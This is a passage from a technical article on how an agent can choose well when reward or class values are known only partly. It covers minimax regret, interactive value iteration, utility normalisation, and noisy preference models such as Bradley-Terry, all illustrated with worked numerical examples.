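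Randomising does better. If the agent picks A with probability *q*, its largest expected regret is 0.7*q* at the low end and 0.3(1 − *q*) at the high end. Both equal 0.21 when *q* = 0.3, and no other strategy can guarantee less regret. Suppose *x* is 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Every strategy is then worth 0.7 on average, while an agent that knew *x* would get 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91, so every strategy has an average regret of 0.21.

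The 0.21 is the largest expected regret before the agent randomises. Once it has picked an action, its regret could be as high as 0.7 for A or 0.3 for B, so a designer who cares about the loss from a single action may still prefer B. If action C from earlier, worth 0.52 + 0.30*x*, is available, choosing it without randomising reduces the largest regret to 0.18.

The choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the agent must pick one option without randomising. E gives good with probability 0.5, fair with 0.25 and bad with 0.25. F gives good with probability 0.35, fair with 0.6 and bad with 0.05. With only these two available, E's largest regret is 0.2 and F's is 0.15, so the agent picks F. If B is also available, F's largest regret rises to 0.35, because B is better than F by that amount at *x* = 0. E's stays at 0.2 and B's is 0.25, so the agent switches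 to E.

### Minimax regret for policies

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this rule to problems with many steps. They represent a policy by a list **f** of the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A second list, **r**, holds the reward for each of these state-action pairs, so the policy is worth **r** · **f**, the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. The feasible rewards form a polytope. The definition has three stages:

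- The regret of **f** under **r** is the largest value of **r** · **g** − **r** · **f** over all policies **g**.
- The maximum regret of **f** is its largest regret over all feasible **r**.
- The minimax-regret policy is the **f** with the smallest maximum regret.

The same definition applies to reward classes, with class counts replacing **f** and class values replacing **r**. If the policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any feasible reward function.

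The calculation is fairly easy when the agent knows only the order of the classes and total counts are equal. A policy's regret is largest at a corner of the value set, and there are only *k* − 1 corners. The agent can find the best achievable worth at each corner by solving an ordinary decision problem with rewards of 0 and 1. One linear program then finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In Weng's two-state example, where values run from 0 for no reward to 1 for a big reward, always choosing *a* has a maximum regret of 1.6 and always choosing *b* has 0.4. An agent that commits at the start to *a* with probability 0.2 and to *b* otherwise lowers the maximum to 0.32.

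Regan and Boutilier mostly work with a harder case, in which every state-action pair has its own unknown reward between two bounds. Fifty such rewards give 2⁵⁰ corners, more than 10¹⁵. Their program avoids listing them:

1. It finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of reward functions.
2. It searches the whole polytope for the reward function under which that policy loses most.
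3. If the loss is no larger than the first step allowed for, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the program adds the new reward function to the list and repeats.

The second step is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Letting these variables take fractional values makes it much faster, and in tests on random problems the average error in minimax regret stayed well under 10%. Ordinary methods plan backwards one step at a time, which would not work here because the worst-case reward function could then change from step to step, when the actual reward function is fixed.

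### Finding a good policy before knowing the rewards

In the main experiment, Regan and Boutilier used 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered yes-or-no questions about whether a given reward was above some bound. The program focused its questions on the rewards that mattered most to its current policy or to the policy that would outperform it by the largest margin.

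On average, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions, and a near-optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total length. A version that always halved the widest range cut the total to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly, and much of what it learned did not affect the choice of policy.

The maximin policies had far higher true regret than the regret-based ones. After the first few questions, the regret-based program also did better on worst-case worth, even though that is the quantity maximin optimises. The regret-based program's questions narrowed the possible values of the rewards that mattered most, which raised the worst case more than optimising for it directly.

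A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changed. The problem had 900 state-action pairs, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret-based program asked about 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% for the maximin version. The simulated user always answered correctly in both tests, so neither test measured how wrong answers would affect the method.

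Finding the exact minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) speeds up the search with a stored list of policies, each of which is best for at least one feasible reward function. The error of an incomplete list is the most the agent could lose, under any feasible rewards, by being limited to the policies on it. For example, a list with A and B but not C has an error of 0.03, because at *x* = 0.7, C is worth 0.73 and the other two are worth 0.7. If the error is ε, the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most 2ε above the smallest possible.

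The algorithm checks for error at the points where policies on the list tie, because the error is always largest at a corner of some policy's region. In tests, 500 policies reduced the error to well under 1% of its starting value. As answers shrink the feasible set, some policies are no longer best for any remaining reward values, and the program can replace them with more useful ones.

### Averaging over a prior

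An agent that assigns probabilities to the possible class values can choose the option with the highest average worth. Worth is linear in the class values, so only their averages matter if the values are independent of how often each class occurs. In the running example, the agent picks B if the average *x* is below 0.7 and A if it is above.

The agent can start by treating every ordered assignment as equally likely. We can draw one by placing *k* − 2 points at random on a line from 0 to 1 and using their positions, from left to right, as the middle classes' values. The points divide the line into *k* − 1 gaps. If we join the ends of the line to make a circle, the join is equivalent to one more random point, so every gap has the same average length. The gaps add up to 1, so that average is 1/(*k* − 1). The average class values are therefore equally spaced. For three classes they are 0, 0.5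 and 1, and the agent picks B.

Abbas argues for equal spacing because unequal gaps would imply information that the order doesn't contain. The argument is based on Laplace's "principle of insufficient reason", which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. Abbas also shows that equal gaps maximise *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a total is spread.

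But equal spacing depends on which quantity the designer treats as uniformly distributed. Fair is exactly as good as a gamble that gives good with probability *x* and bad otherwise, so *x*³ is the chance that three such gambles all give good. A designer who knows nothing about *x* knows nothing about *x*³ either. If *x*³ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average *x* is 3/4, and the agent picks A. More generally, a uniform prior on *x*ᵐ gives an average *x* of *m*/(*m* + 1), so the designer can get any average between 0 and 1 by choosing *m*.

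The values assigned by equal spacing also depend on how finely the designer divides the classes. Suppose the designer adds two classes, "poor" and "mediocre", between bad and fair. Neither A nor B produces them, but the value of fair rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the agent switches from B to A.

Methods can also differ in how they use extra information. *Some Notes on Maximum Entropy Utility* (2019) points out that maximising entropy still gives equal gaps when the gaps are known to increase. The paper proposes averaging the corners of the remaining value set instead, which gives gaps of 2/18, 5/18 and 11/18 for four classes with increasing gaps. Suppose the agent in the running example learns that fair is closer to good than to bad. Maximising entropy then puts *x* at 0.5, the edge of the remaining range, and favours B, whereas averaging the corners puts *x* at 0.75 and favours A.

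A prior can still be useful if a designer has evidence for it, such as class values from similar tasks.

### From partial preferences to a utility function

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong tried to build utility functions from *partial preferences*, which each compare only some of the possible worlds. An early version compared just two kinds of world at a time, so it couldn't express a preference such as "the more people smile, the better". In July he replaced it with ordered chains of worlds. A chain with *n* steps gets utilities from −*n* to *n*, spaced 2 apart, so worlds ranked bad, fair and good get −2, 0 and 2. Worlds outside the chain get 0.

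When the order has branches, Armstrong chooses the utilities that respect the order and minimise the sum of the squared gaps, while holding the total of the gaps fixed. This makes the gaps as even as the order allows. If a preference runs in a circle, he gives all the worlds in the circle the same utility.

One objection concerns preferences about worlds that have nothing in common. Someone might prefer more social connection when everyone has food and shelter, and also prefer a good safety net when living in extreme poverty. These preferences form two separate chains, and the method centres both on zero:

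| World | Utility |
|---|---|
| Needs met, much social connection | 1 |
| Needs met, little social connection | −1 |
| Extreme poverty, good safety net | 1 |
| Extreme poverty, no safety net | −1 |

Extreme poverty with a safety net thus ranks above having every need met but little social connection. Armstrong replied that if no other preference connects the chains, a weighted sum is the only reasonable way to combine them. Most people prefer plenty to poverty, and stating that preference would link the chains, but the method gives a misleading answer if nobody thinks to state it.

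In September, Armstrong redefined a partial preference as a single change that makes a world worse, such as removing one person. Worlds linked by such changes form a chain. The gap between two worlds in a chain is the number of changes separating them, rescaled so that each chain has a total range of 1. Worlds in different chains remain uncompared until the agent combines several preferences.

Adding the resulting utilities counted some preferences twice. If someone prefers good to fair and fair to bad, each with weight 1, the sum puts good 1 above bad. Adding a preference for good over bad, also with weight 1, raises that gap to 2, although the first two preferences already imply the third. Armstrong therefore treated each preference as a spring that pulls the gap between two worlds towards its weight, and looked for the utilities that minimise the total squared stretch. With all three preferences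 at weight 1, the gaps from bad to fair and from fair to good are each 2/3, which puts good 4/3 above bad.

The weights now determine *x*. If the only preferences are good over fair, with weight 2, and fair over bad, with weight 1, the gaps are 2 and 1, so *x* is 1/3. If the weights are equal, *x* is 1/2, as with equal spacing. Someone who knows how strong the preferences are can supply the weights, but they can't be derived from the order alone. The new method still gives unconnected groups of worlds the same average utility, so the objection about poverty applies to it too.

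A related problem is that adding almost identical worlds to a chain shifts its average. *Full toy model for preference learning*, which applies the spring method to a worked example, suggests that machine learning could recognise unimportant differences and give them very low weight. The example doesn't test this, because Armstrong adds the unimportant differences himself and assumes that the algorithm would spot them.

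### Averaging candidate reward functions

The agent may have a finite list of complete reward functions, which is the second meaning of "discrete reward function" given earlier. In Stuart Armstrong's version of this setup, the agent values a policy by averaging its total reward under each candidate function, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. This works if the candidates' rewards are in the same unit.

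If the agent knows each candidate reward function only up to a positive affine transformation, the candidates' odds may not determine which option has the highest average reward. Adding a constant to one candidate doesn't change the ranking of options, because it raises every option's average by the same amount. But multiplying one candidate's values by ten affects the agent's choices as much as multiplying that candidate's odds by ten, even though the preferences the candidate represents stay the same. As Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a weighted sum of such functions has no definite meaning until someone fixes their scales.

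So far, bad has always been 0 and good 1. We could equally fix the values of a different pair of classes and let the third vary. The table shows the agent's choice under three such scales. The first two rules cover every *x* between 0 and 1. The last column averages the two candidates, *x* = 0.5 and *x* = 0.9, which we assume are equally likely.

| Fixed values | Varying value | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret | Highest average |
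|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad 0, good 1 | Fair is *x* | B | A with probability 0.3 | Tie |
| Bad 0, fair 1 | Good is 1/*x* | A | B | B |
| Fair 0, good 1 | Bad is −*x*/(1 − *x*) | A | A | A |

For any single *x*, all three scales rank the actions the same way, but they differ in how much weight they give each value of *x*. On the second scale, good becomes enormously valuable when *x* is small, so the agent can't risk missing it. On the third, bad becomes terrible when *x* is close to 1. Seidenfeld and colleagues also use the second scale to show that a change of units can make a bounded set of utilities unbounded. They avoid this by adding a worst and a best option fixed at 0 and 1. This makes their proof work, but it doesn't mean that the gap between those options matters equally under every candidate. The one response that doesn't depend on the scale is to rank two options only when their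 order is the same for every *x*.

Researchers have proposed several ways to set a common scale:

- *Min-max* makes the gap between the best and worst outcomes 1 for every candidate. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* questions why the worst outcome should matter, and warns that it could leave an agent open to extortion.
- *Mean-max* makes the gap between the best policy and an average or random one equal to 1. Armstrong long favoured it, but in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he objects that "random policy" is not well defined.
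- *Variance* normalisation gives every candidate's utilities the same spread. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends it as the fairest way to balance different people or moral theories.

When only A and B are available, all three make the gap between them the same size under each candidate, so the choice depends only on which candidate is more probable. This ignores how large the gap originally was. A candidate with *x* = 0.69 would count as much as one with *x* = 0.99, although B is better by only 0.01 under the first and A is better by 0.29 under the second.

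The methods can disagree when there are more options. Suppose there is also an action D, worth 0.3 + 0.45*x*, which is not the best action for any value of *x*. Min-max still leaves A and B tied when *x* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. But if mean-max averages over all three actions, it gives slightly more weight to the candidate with *x* = 0.5, so B ranks first. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* includes an axiom that exact copies of an option should make no difference, but this does not cover D, which is not a copy of A or B.

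Averaging gets harder if the candidates also disagree about probabilities. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved a theorem in 1989 about two people who have different beliefs and different utilities but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes. No combination of one set of beliefs and one utility function respects every strict preference the two people share, except each person's own.

For example, suppose an action gives fair with probability *p* and bad otherwise, and let *x* be the value of fair when bad is worth 0 and good is worth 1. One hypothesis sets *p* at 0.9 and *x* at 0.1, and the other sets *p* at 0.1 and *x* at 0.9. The action is worth *px* = 0.09 under both, so under either hypothesis the agent should prefer a gamble that gives good with probability 0.1 and bad otherwise. If the agent averages *p* and *x* separately, it gets 0.5 for each, values the action at 0.25, and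 wrongly prefers it to the gamble. The agent should calculate the action's value under each hypothesis and then average the results, which gives 0.09.

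## Finding the missing values by comparing gambles and sequences

An agent with a tutor can ask questions that shrink its initial value set. If the tutor compares mixtures of classes, even yes-or-no answers give cardinal information, whereas asking whether fair is better than bad would only repeat the order of the classes.

### The standard gamble

Decision analysts use a question called the *standard gamble*. The tutor chooses between fair for certain and a gamble that gives good with probability *p* and bad otherwise. With bad at 0 and good at 1, the gamble is worth *p*. If the tutor prefers fair, its value *x* is at least *p*, and if the tutor prefers the gamble, *x* is at most *p*. The agent chooses *p*, so the tutor never has to state a number.

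If the agent always sets *p* at the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves that range. For a tutor whose *x* is 0.62, the first four questions go as follows:

| *p* | Tutor prefers | Remaining range of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fair | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | Fair | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

Ten questions narrow the range to less than 0.001. With more classes, the agent can ask a separate series of questions about each middle class. To place the eight middle classes of a ten-class scale within 0.01 each, it needs at most 7 × 8 = 56 questions.

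In their experiments, Regan and Boutilier use questions about whether a reward is above some bound. These questions seem to require a tutor who thinks in numbers, but they point out that a designer can rephrase them as standard gambles. They also argue that answering yes or no takes less mental effort than stating a reward.

### Sequences in place of gambles

The agent can ask the same question without mentioning probabilities by having the tutor compare sequences of outcomes. Suppose the tutor compares one bad and one good outcome with two fair ones. The first pair is worth 0 + 1 = 1 and the second is worth 2*x*, so the tutor's answer shows whether *x* is above or below 0.5, as a standard gamble with *p* = 0.5 would. Longer sequences give other thresholds. For example, comparing seven good and three bad outcomes with ten fair ones shows whether *x* is above 0.7.

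In Weng's two-state example, the agent must compare 2 small rewards with 1.6 big rewards and 0.4 steps without a reward. A tutor can't easily picture 1.6 rewards, so the agent can multiply everything by five and ask the tutor to compare ten small rewards with eight big ones and two steps without a reward. It can also divide everything by two and ask the tutor to compare a certain small reward with a 0.8 chance of a big one. Either way, the tutor judges whether a small reward is worth more than 0.8 of a big one.

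The two versions are equivalent only if the tutor's preferences meet two different assumptions. A gamble produces only one of its outcomes, and inferring a value from the tutor's answer relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. A sequence produces all its outcomes, so their values must add up, with each outcome contributing the same amount whatever else the sequence contains. Weng's conditions on count vectors ensure this.

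For example, a hotel guest might judge a two-night stay by its worse night, and so prefer two fair nights to one bad and one good. From this the agent concludes that *x* is at least 0.5. But for a single night, the guest might prefer a 0.4 chance of a good night to a fair one for certain, which would mean *x* is at most 0.4. The value of one night does not determine how the guest judges two, so the agent can't use the sequence question to find *x*.

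### Interactive Value Iteration

*Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) builds such questions into value iteration, a standard planning method. Value iteration starts by giving every state a value of zero, then sweeps through the states repeatedly. For each state, it estimates the value of each action, using the previous sweep's estimates for everything that comes later, and keeps the highest value. It stops when the estimates barely change between sweeps.

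The interactive version keeps class-count vectors instead of numbers. It assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the order of the classes, and that the tutor never makes a mistake. To choose between two vectors, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether one vector dominates the other. If so, it keeps the dominant one.
2. Otherwise, it runs the linear program described earlier, which finds the smallest possible difference between the first vector's worth and the second's. If this is zero or more, it keeps the first vector. If not, it runs the same test with the vectors swapped.
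3. If neither test settles the choice, it asks the tutor which vector is better.
4. It adds the answer to the value set as a new inequality.

The two vectors that stalled Q-learning earlier, (0.56, 0.85, 0.59) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.9), with bad outcomes listed first, are an example. Neither dominates, and the first is better only if *x* is above about 0.56, so the linear program can't choose between them either. If the tutor prefers the first vector, the agent rules out every lower *x*. If it later has to compare two fair outcomes with one bad and one good, it can infer that the fair ones are better without asking the tutor again.

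A tutor may find two lists of decimals hard to compare. With three classes, the agent can simplify the question by cancelling what the lists share. The first list then has 0.55 more fair outcomes, while the second has 0.24 more bad ones and 0.31 more good ones. Dividing by 0.55 gives a standard gamble, a choice between a fair outcome for certain and a 0.56 chance of a good one, with a bad one otherwise.

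With four classes, a single answer can restrict two unknown values together. Let the middle classes be worth *x* and *y*, with *x* ≤ *y*. Suppose the tutor prefers getting one outcome from each middle class to getting one from the worst class and one from the best. Then *x* + *y* is at least 1, which removes half of the triangle of possible values. This implies that *y* is at least 0.5, though it doesn't fix either value. So the agent can choose the second-best class for certain over an even chance of best or worst without asking the tutor about that comparison.

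Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions the agent needs to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. A rough count shows why there is such a limit, since each sweep over *n* states and *m* actions involves at most *n*(*m* − 1) comparisons. In a problem with 90 states, ten actions and a discount rate of 0.95, about 135 sweeps bring the changes in worth below 0.001, which takes roughly 109,000 comparisons. In tests on a problem of that size, the original algorithm asked only 189 questions on average, because dominance and earlier answers settled the other comparisons.

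### Asking fewer questions

Those tests come from Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015). In *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, they make three changes that reduce the number of queries further.

The agent first delays its questions until it has worked out all the vectors. The original algorithm asks as soon as it reaches two vectors it can't compare, even if a third vector would have made the question unnecessary. Suppose an agent considers A, then B, then an action that gives good with probability 0.8 and fair otherwise. The original algorithm asks the tutor about A and B, then finds that the last action dominates both. An agent that delays its questions doesn't need to ask any in this case.

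The agent also *prioritises* its questions, since one answer can settle others. Gilbert and colleagues test three ways of scoring a question:

- Count how many other open questions each answer would settle, and take the smaller number. This is expensive, because it can require up to four linear programs for every other question.
- Use the results of the linear programs from step 2 to estimate how much of the value set lies on each side of the question, and take the smaller side.
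- Draw a sample of possible value assignments, 5,000 in the tests, and count how many fall on each side. The best question splits the sample most evenly.

These scores can favour different questions. Suppose there are three classes, and the open questions are whether *x* is above 0.56, 0.7 or 0.9. If every *x* is equally likely, sampling favours 0.56, because it gives the most even split. Counting settled questions favours 0.7, because either answer settles one of the other two. If the agent asked about 0.56 and *x* was higher, both other questions would stay open. In the tests, all three scores worked about equally well, with sampling slightly ahead.

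Finally, the agent tolerates small mistakes in early sweeps, when its estimates are still rough. It treats one vector as beaten by another if the second could be worse by at most a small margin. This margin shrinks with every sweep, and the algorithm can't stop until the margin is close to zero, so an early mistake can slow the agent down but shouldn't affect the final policy.

The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs. The random problems had 300 states, five actions and ten classes. The server problem was like the one in the previous section. In the care problem, the agent helped a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands, and had to decide how intrusive each prompt should be.

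| Method | Random problems | Servers | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 120 | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delayed questions | About 85 | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Delayed and prioritised | About 55 | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Delayed and prioritised, with small early mistakes | About 40 | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Together, the three changes removed between 58% and 67% of the questions. On the random problems, tolerating small mistakes helped more than prioritising did, which surprised the researchers. The number of questions depended much more on the number of classes than on the number of states. This makes sense because each extra class adds another unknown value to find, while extra states add only comparisons.

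Waiting several sweeps before asking questions reduces their number even further. In a preliminary test with 50 states, five actions and ten classes, Gilbert and colleagues needed only about 25 questions when they waited three sweeps. But the agent has to keep every vector that might still be best, and the number of these can grow very quickly.

In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy finish planning before they question the user. Their program first computes an approximate set of the policies that are best for at least one assignment of values. It then asks the user to make comparisons, each time choosing the one that most evenly splits 1,000 sampled assignments. Because planning doesn't depend on the user, the same set of policies can serve many people with different preferences.

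Their program doesn't need to know the order of the classes either. In one of their examples, a person can spend time in their hometown or at the beach, where some activities are sporty and others artistic. The first question might be whether a sporty activity is worth more than an artistic one, and either answer rules out half of the possible values.

### What a question is worth

The agent doesn't need to know *x* precisely if it only has to choose between A (fair for certain) and B (good with probability 0.7, otherwise bad). Suppose every *x* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Without asking, the agent picks B, worth 0.7. If it knew *x*, it would pick B whenever *x* was below 0.7, and A otherwise. In the 30% of cases where it picked A, *x* would average 0.85, so the agent's overall average would be

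0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.745.

Knowing *x* exactly is therefore worth 0.045. Asking only whether *x* is above 0.7 is worth just as much, because the answer always leads to the same choice as knowing *x* exactly.

Questions at other thresholds are worth less. If the agent asks whether *x* is above some *p* and the answer is yes, *x* averages (1 + *p*)/2. The agent switches to A only if this average is above 0.7, which means *p* must be above 0.4. The question is then worth (1 − *p*)(*p* − 0.4)/2.

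| Threshold *p* | Worth of the question |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 |

The question at 0.5 narrows down *x* fastest, but it provides only a little over half of the possible gain. The question at 0.3 also rules out some values of *x*, but it has no value because the agent picks B whatever the answer. Interactive Value Iteration would use the question at 0.7 here, since its questions always compare options the agent is considering.

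The size of the gain depends on the prior. If *x*³ is uniform instead of *x*, the agent initially picks A, which is worth 0.75 on average, and learning *x* adds 0.06 on average. But the question at 0.7 gives the whole gain under any prior.

With more actions, many of an agent's questions can bring only small gains. Suppose the agent can also take action C from earlier, which is best when *x* is between 0.6 and about 0.74. With *x* uniform again, asking whether *x* is above 0.7 is still worth 0.045. The agent needs a second question to be sure of the best action, but that question adds only about 0.002, because C is never much better than the alternatives.

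Whether the second question is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes the tutor and how often the agent can reuse the answer. If the effort for each question counts as a loss of 0.01 of the gap from bad to good, an agent that makes this choice once should ask only the first. If it will make the same choice 1,000 times, the second answer brings a total gain of about twice that gap, far more than the loss. Interactive Value Iteration doesn't weigh the gain against the effort, so it queries the tutor about any pair it can't compare, even when the answer would make little difference.

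### Whether people can answer consistently

All of these methods assume that the tutor's answers reflect one fixed set of class values. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, consider it unrealistic to expect users to know these values, even if they exist. Comparisons require less of the user, but a person's answers may still not fit any single *x*.

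Suppose a tutor prefers fair for certain to a 0.8 chance of good (with bad as the alternative throughout), so *x* is at least 0.8. The agent then offers a choice between a 0.25 chance of fair and a 0.2 chance of good, and the tutor prefers the chance of good. That implies 0.2 ≥ 0.25*x*, so *x* is at most 0.8. Unless the tutor is indifferent in both cases, no *x* fits both answers. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to choices of this kind in 1953, and many people make them. Such choices violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of bad mixed into each option.

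The agent could treat one of the answers as a mistake, show the tutor how the two questions are related, and ask which answer to change. A tutor who accepts independence will probably want to change one, but a tutor who cares about certainty for its own sake may stand by both. In that case, no single value for fair describes what they want.

A designer could also ask only about pairs in which both options are risky. If the attraction of certainty causes the inconsistency, these answers should agree with each other. But A is a sure outcome, so an *x* learned from risky pairs may not predict whether the tutor would want the agent to choose A. Asking directly about A and B solves this problem for that choice, but the answer may not carry over to others. Sequence questions avoid probabilities, but they give wrong values for tutors like the hotel guest.

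The agent may not notice an inconsistency, because it asks a question only if the value set allows both answers, so no answer can contradict the earlier ones. Suppose *x* is 0.9, but on the first question the tutor mistakenly says they prefer a 0.5 chance of good to fair. The range becomes 0 to 0.5. If every later answer is correct, the range closes in on 0.5, and the agent confidently picks B, which is worth 0.2 less than A. To catch such an error, the agent must ask some questions it thinks it can already answer. Weng and colleagues warn that the value set can easily collapse when a tutor makes mistakes, and they replace it with a model that allows for error.

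The complexity of the question can also matter. Benavent and Zanuttini suggest that someone deciding whether to play a lottery thinks about winning the jackpot or nothing, and is less likely to consider the smaller prizes. A standard gamble has only two outcomes, but a question from Interactive Value Iteration can involve ten classes on each side, so a tutor who ignores the less striking ones could easily answer wrongly.

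Instead of comparisons, they propose letting the user correct the agent while it acts. If the agent picks A and the user says it should have picked B, the agent learns that *x* is at most 0.7, as if it had asked. The user can also name the outcome they were hoping for. Suppose a driver tells a navigation device to take a longer road for its view of a canyon. If the driver names only the road, the device may take it briefly and then switch to the shorter one. If the driver also mentions the canyon, the device can stay on the road until the canyon comes into view.

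Users also give cardinal information when they name the outcome they hope for. Benavent and Zanuttini assume that the user names the outcome with the highest product of probability and value, with values measured from the worst one. The earlier action F gives good with probability 0.35, fair with 0.6 and bad with 0.05. If the user chooses F and hopes for fair, then 0.6*x* is at least 0.35, so *x* is at least about 0.58. If the user hopes for good, *x* is at most about 0.58. Measuring from the worst value ensures that adding a constant to every class value doesn't change which outcome the user would name.

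This inference is only as reliable as the assumption about how users pick the outcome they name. Benavent and Zanuttini's experiments, whose results favour continual interaction between user and agent, used randomly generated decision problems. They measured how much advice an agent needs if the advice fits this assumption, but didn't test whether people's advice would fit it.

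## Inferring values from noisy choices, ratings and response times

Error-free questioning needs a tutor who always gives the same answer to the same question. A real tutor who judges the same pair many times may usually prefer fair to bad but sometimes prefer bad to fair. These lapses can help an agent infer values, because people tend to make more of them when two options are close in value.

### From choice rates to value differences

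Suppose the tutor's impression of each option is its value *u* plus a random error, and the tutor picks the option with the better impression. The probability of picking option *i* over option *j* then depends on the difference in value:

P(*i* over *j*) = *F*(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ).

The function *F* describes the noise. *F*(*d*) is the probability that the error on *j* exceeds the error on *i* by less than *d*. The *Bradley-Terry model* assumes that *F* is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). The odds of picking *i* are then e^*d* to 1, and taking logarithms gives

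ln( P / (1 − P) ) = *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ.

The left side is the log-odds, which the agent can estimate by counting answers. Suppose the tutor prefers fair to bad 73.1% of the time and good to fair 95.3% of the time. The log-odds are 1 and 3, so the gap from fair to good is three times the gap from bad to fair. With bad at 0 and good at 1, the value of fair is *x* = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

The tutor has compared only single classes, with no gambles or sequences, so the sizes of the gaps come from the assumed noise. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the same two rates give gaps of about 0.62 and 1.67, and *x* is about 0.27. If the agent assumes only that *F* is increasing and the same for every pair, the answers show that the second gap is larger than the first. This puts *x* below 0.5, and any *x* below 0.5 fits some such *F*.

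That is enough to choose B (good with probability 0.7, otherwise bad) over A (fair for certain), since B is better whenever *x* is below 0.7. With some other rates, the choice depends on the noise model. If the tutor prefers fair to bad 91.7% of the time and good to fair 73.1% of the time, logistic noise gives *x* = 0.706, so A is better, while normal noise gives 0.692, so B is better.

Asking the tutor to compare bad with good directly would help little. In the first example, the logistic model predicts that the tutor chooses good 98.2% of the time, and the normal model predicts 98.9%. Telling the two models apart would take more than 1,400 answers, even if the agent knew the other two rates exactly. The noise may also differ between pairs. If the tutor's errors are four times as large when comparing bad with fair as when comparing fair with good, log-odds of 1 for the first pair and 3 for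 the second correspond to gaps of 4 and 3, so *x* is 0.57.

Under this approach, a tutor who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the classes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to earn −10 or a prize. The risky action is better if the prize is above 10. But an error-free tutor who compares outcomes ranks the prize above 0 and 0 above −10 whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the comparisons can't determine the best action.

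### The point of indifference

The agent needs to assume much less about the shape of the noise if the tutor compares mixtures. In a standard gamble, the tutor chooses between fair for certain and a chance *p* of good (otherwise bad). The two options are equally good when *p* equals *x*, so the tutor should pick each about half the time at that point, and the agent can look for the *p* at which the choice rate crosses 50%. The agent still has to assume that the tutor picks the better option more often than not and values gambles by their expected utility. The errors can be logistic or normal, and larger for some gambles than for others, without moving the crossing point.

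Finding the crossing point precisely takes many answers. For the tutor with *x* = 0.25 and logistic noise, the gap from bad to good is 4 on the log-odds scale. At *p* = 0.30 the gamble is better than fair by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the tutor picks it only 55% of the time. The agent needs about 400 answers to distinguish that rate from 50%. An agent that assumes the logistic model can also learn from questions far from the crossing point, so it needs fewer questions.

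The choice between A and B depends only on the question at *p* = 0.7, where this tutor picks the gamble 86% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of nine answers is right more than 99% of the time.

### Q-learning with an unreliable tutor

Weng and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons of whole class-count vectors. The log-odds that the tutor prefers one vector to another are *c* times the difference in their worth, where *c* measures the tutor's precision. At *c* = 0 the tutor answers at random, and as *c* grows the answers approach perfect reliability. Doubling every class value and halving *c* gives the same probabilities, so the agent can't estimate both *c* and the scale of the values. Weng and colleagues fix *c* while fitting the values, then rescale them so that the best class is worth 1.

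Whenever Q-learning has to compare two vectors, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It finds the class values that make the tutor's past answers most probable.
2. It draws many random samples from those answers, with replacement, and refits the values to each sample. The spread of the results gives a range for each class value.
3. It calculates the highest and lowest probability that the tutor would prefer the first vector, given those ranges.
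4. If both probabilities are on the same side of 1/2, it accepts the model's prediction. Otherwise, it asks the tutor and adds the answer to its data.

The first of the two vectors that stalled Q-learning earlier is better when *x* is above about 0.56. If the agent's range for *x* is 0.6 to 0.8, it can choose the first vector without asking, but if the range is 0.5 to 0.7, it asks. A wrong answer shifts the estimate but doesn't permanently rule out the true value, so later answers can correct it.

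Weng and colleagues tested the method on random decision problems with five actions and rewards between 0 and 99, averaging the results over 20 runs of 100,000 steps each. With 100 states, the agent sent about 8% to 20% of its comparisons to the tutor, and the share grew as the number of classes rose from 5 to 25. With 20 classes, the share was about 10% to 16% and increased slightly with the number of states.

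The algorithm makes at least one comparison per step, so 8% still means at least 8,000 questions in a run, far more than most people would answer.

The values learned using the model's predictions differed on average from those of ordinary Q-learning with the true rewards by less than 1% of the largest single reward. But Weng and colleagues don't report how often their simulated tutor was wrong, so the result doesn't show how much error the method can tolerate.

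### What people compare when they judge behaviour

An agent that learns from comparisons also has to know what the tutor is comparing. When a tutor watches two short clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one, researchers usually assume that the tutor compares *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare *regret*, which here means how far the actions in each clip fall short of the best available ones.

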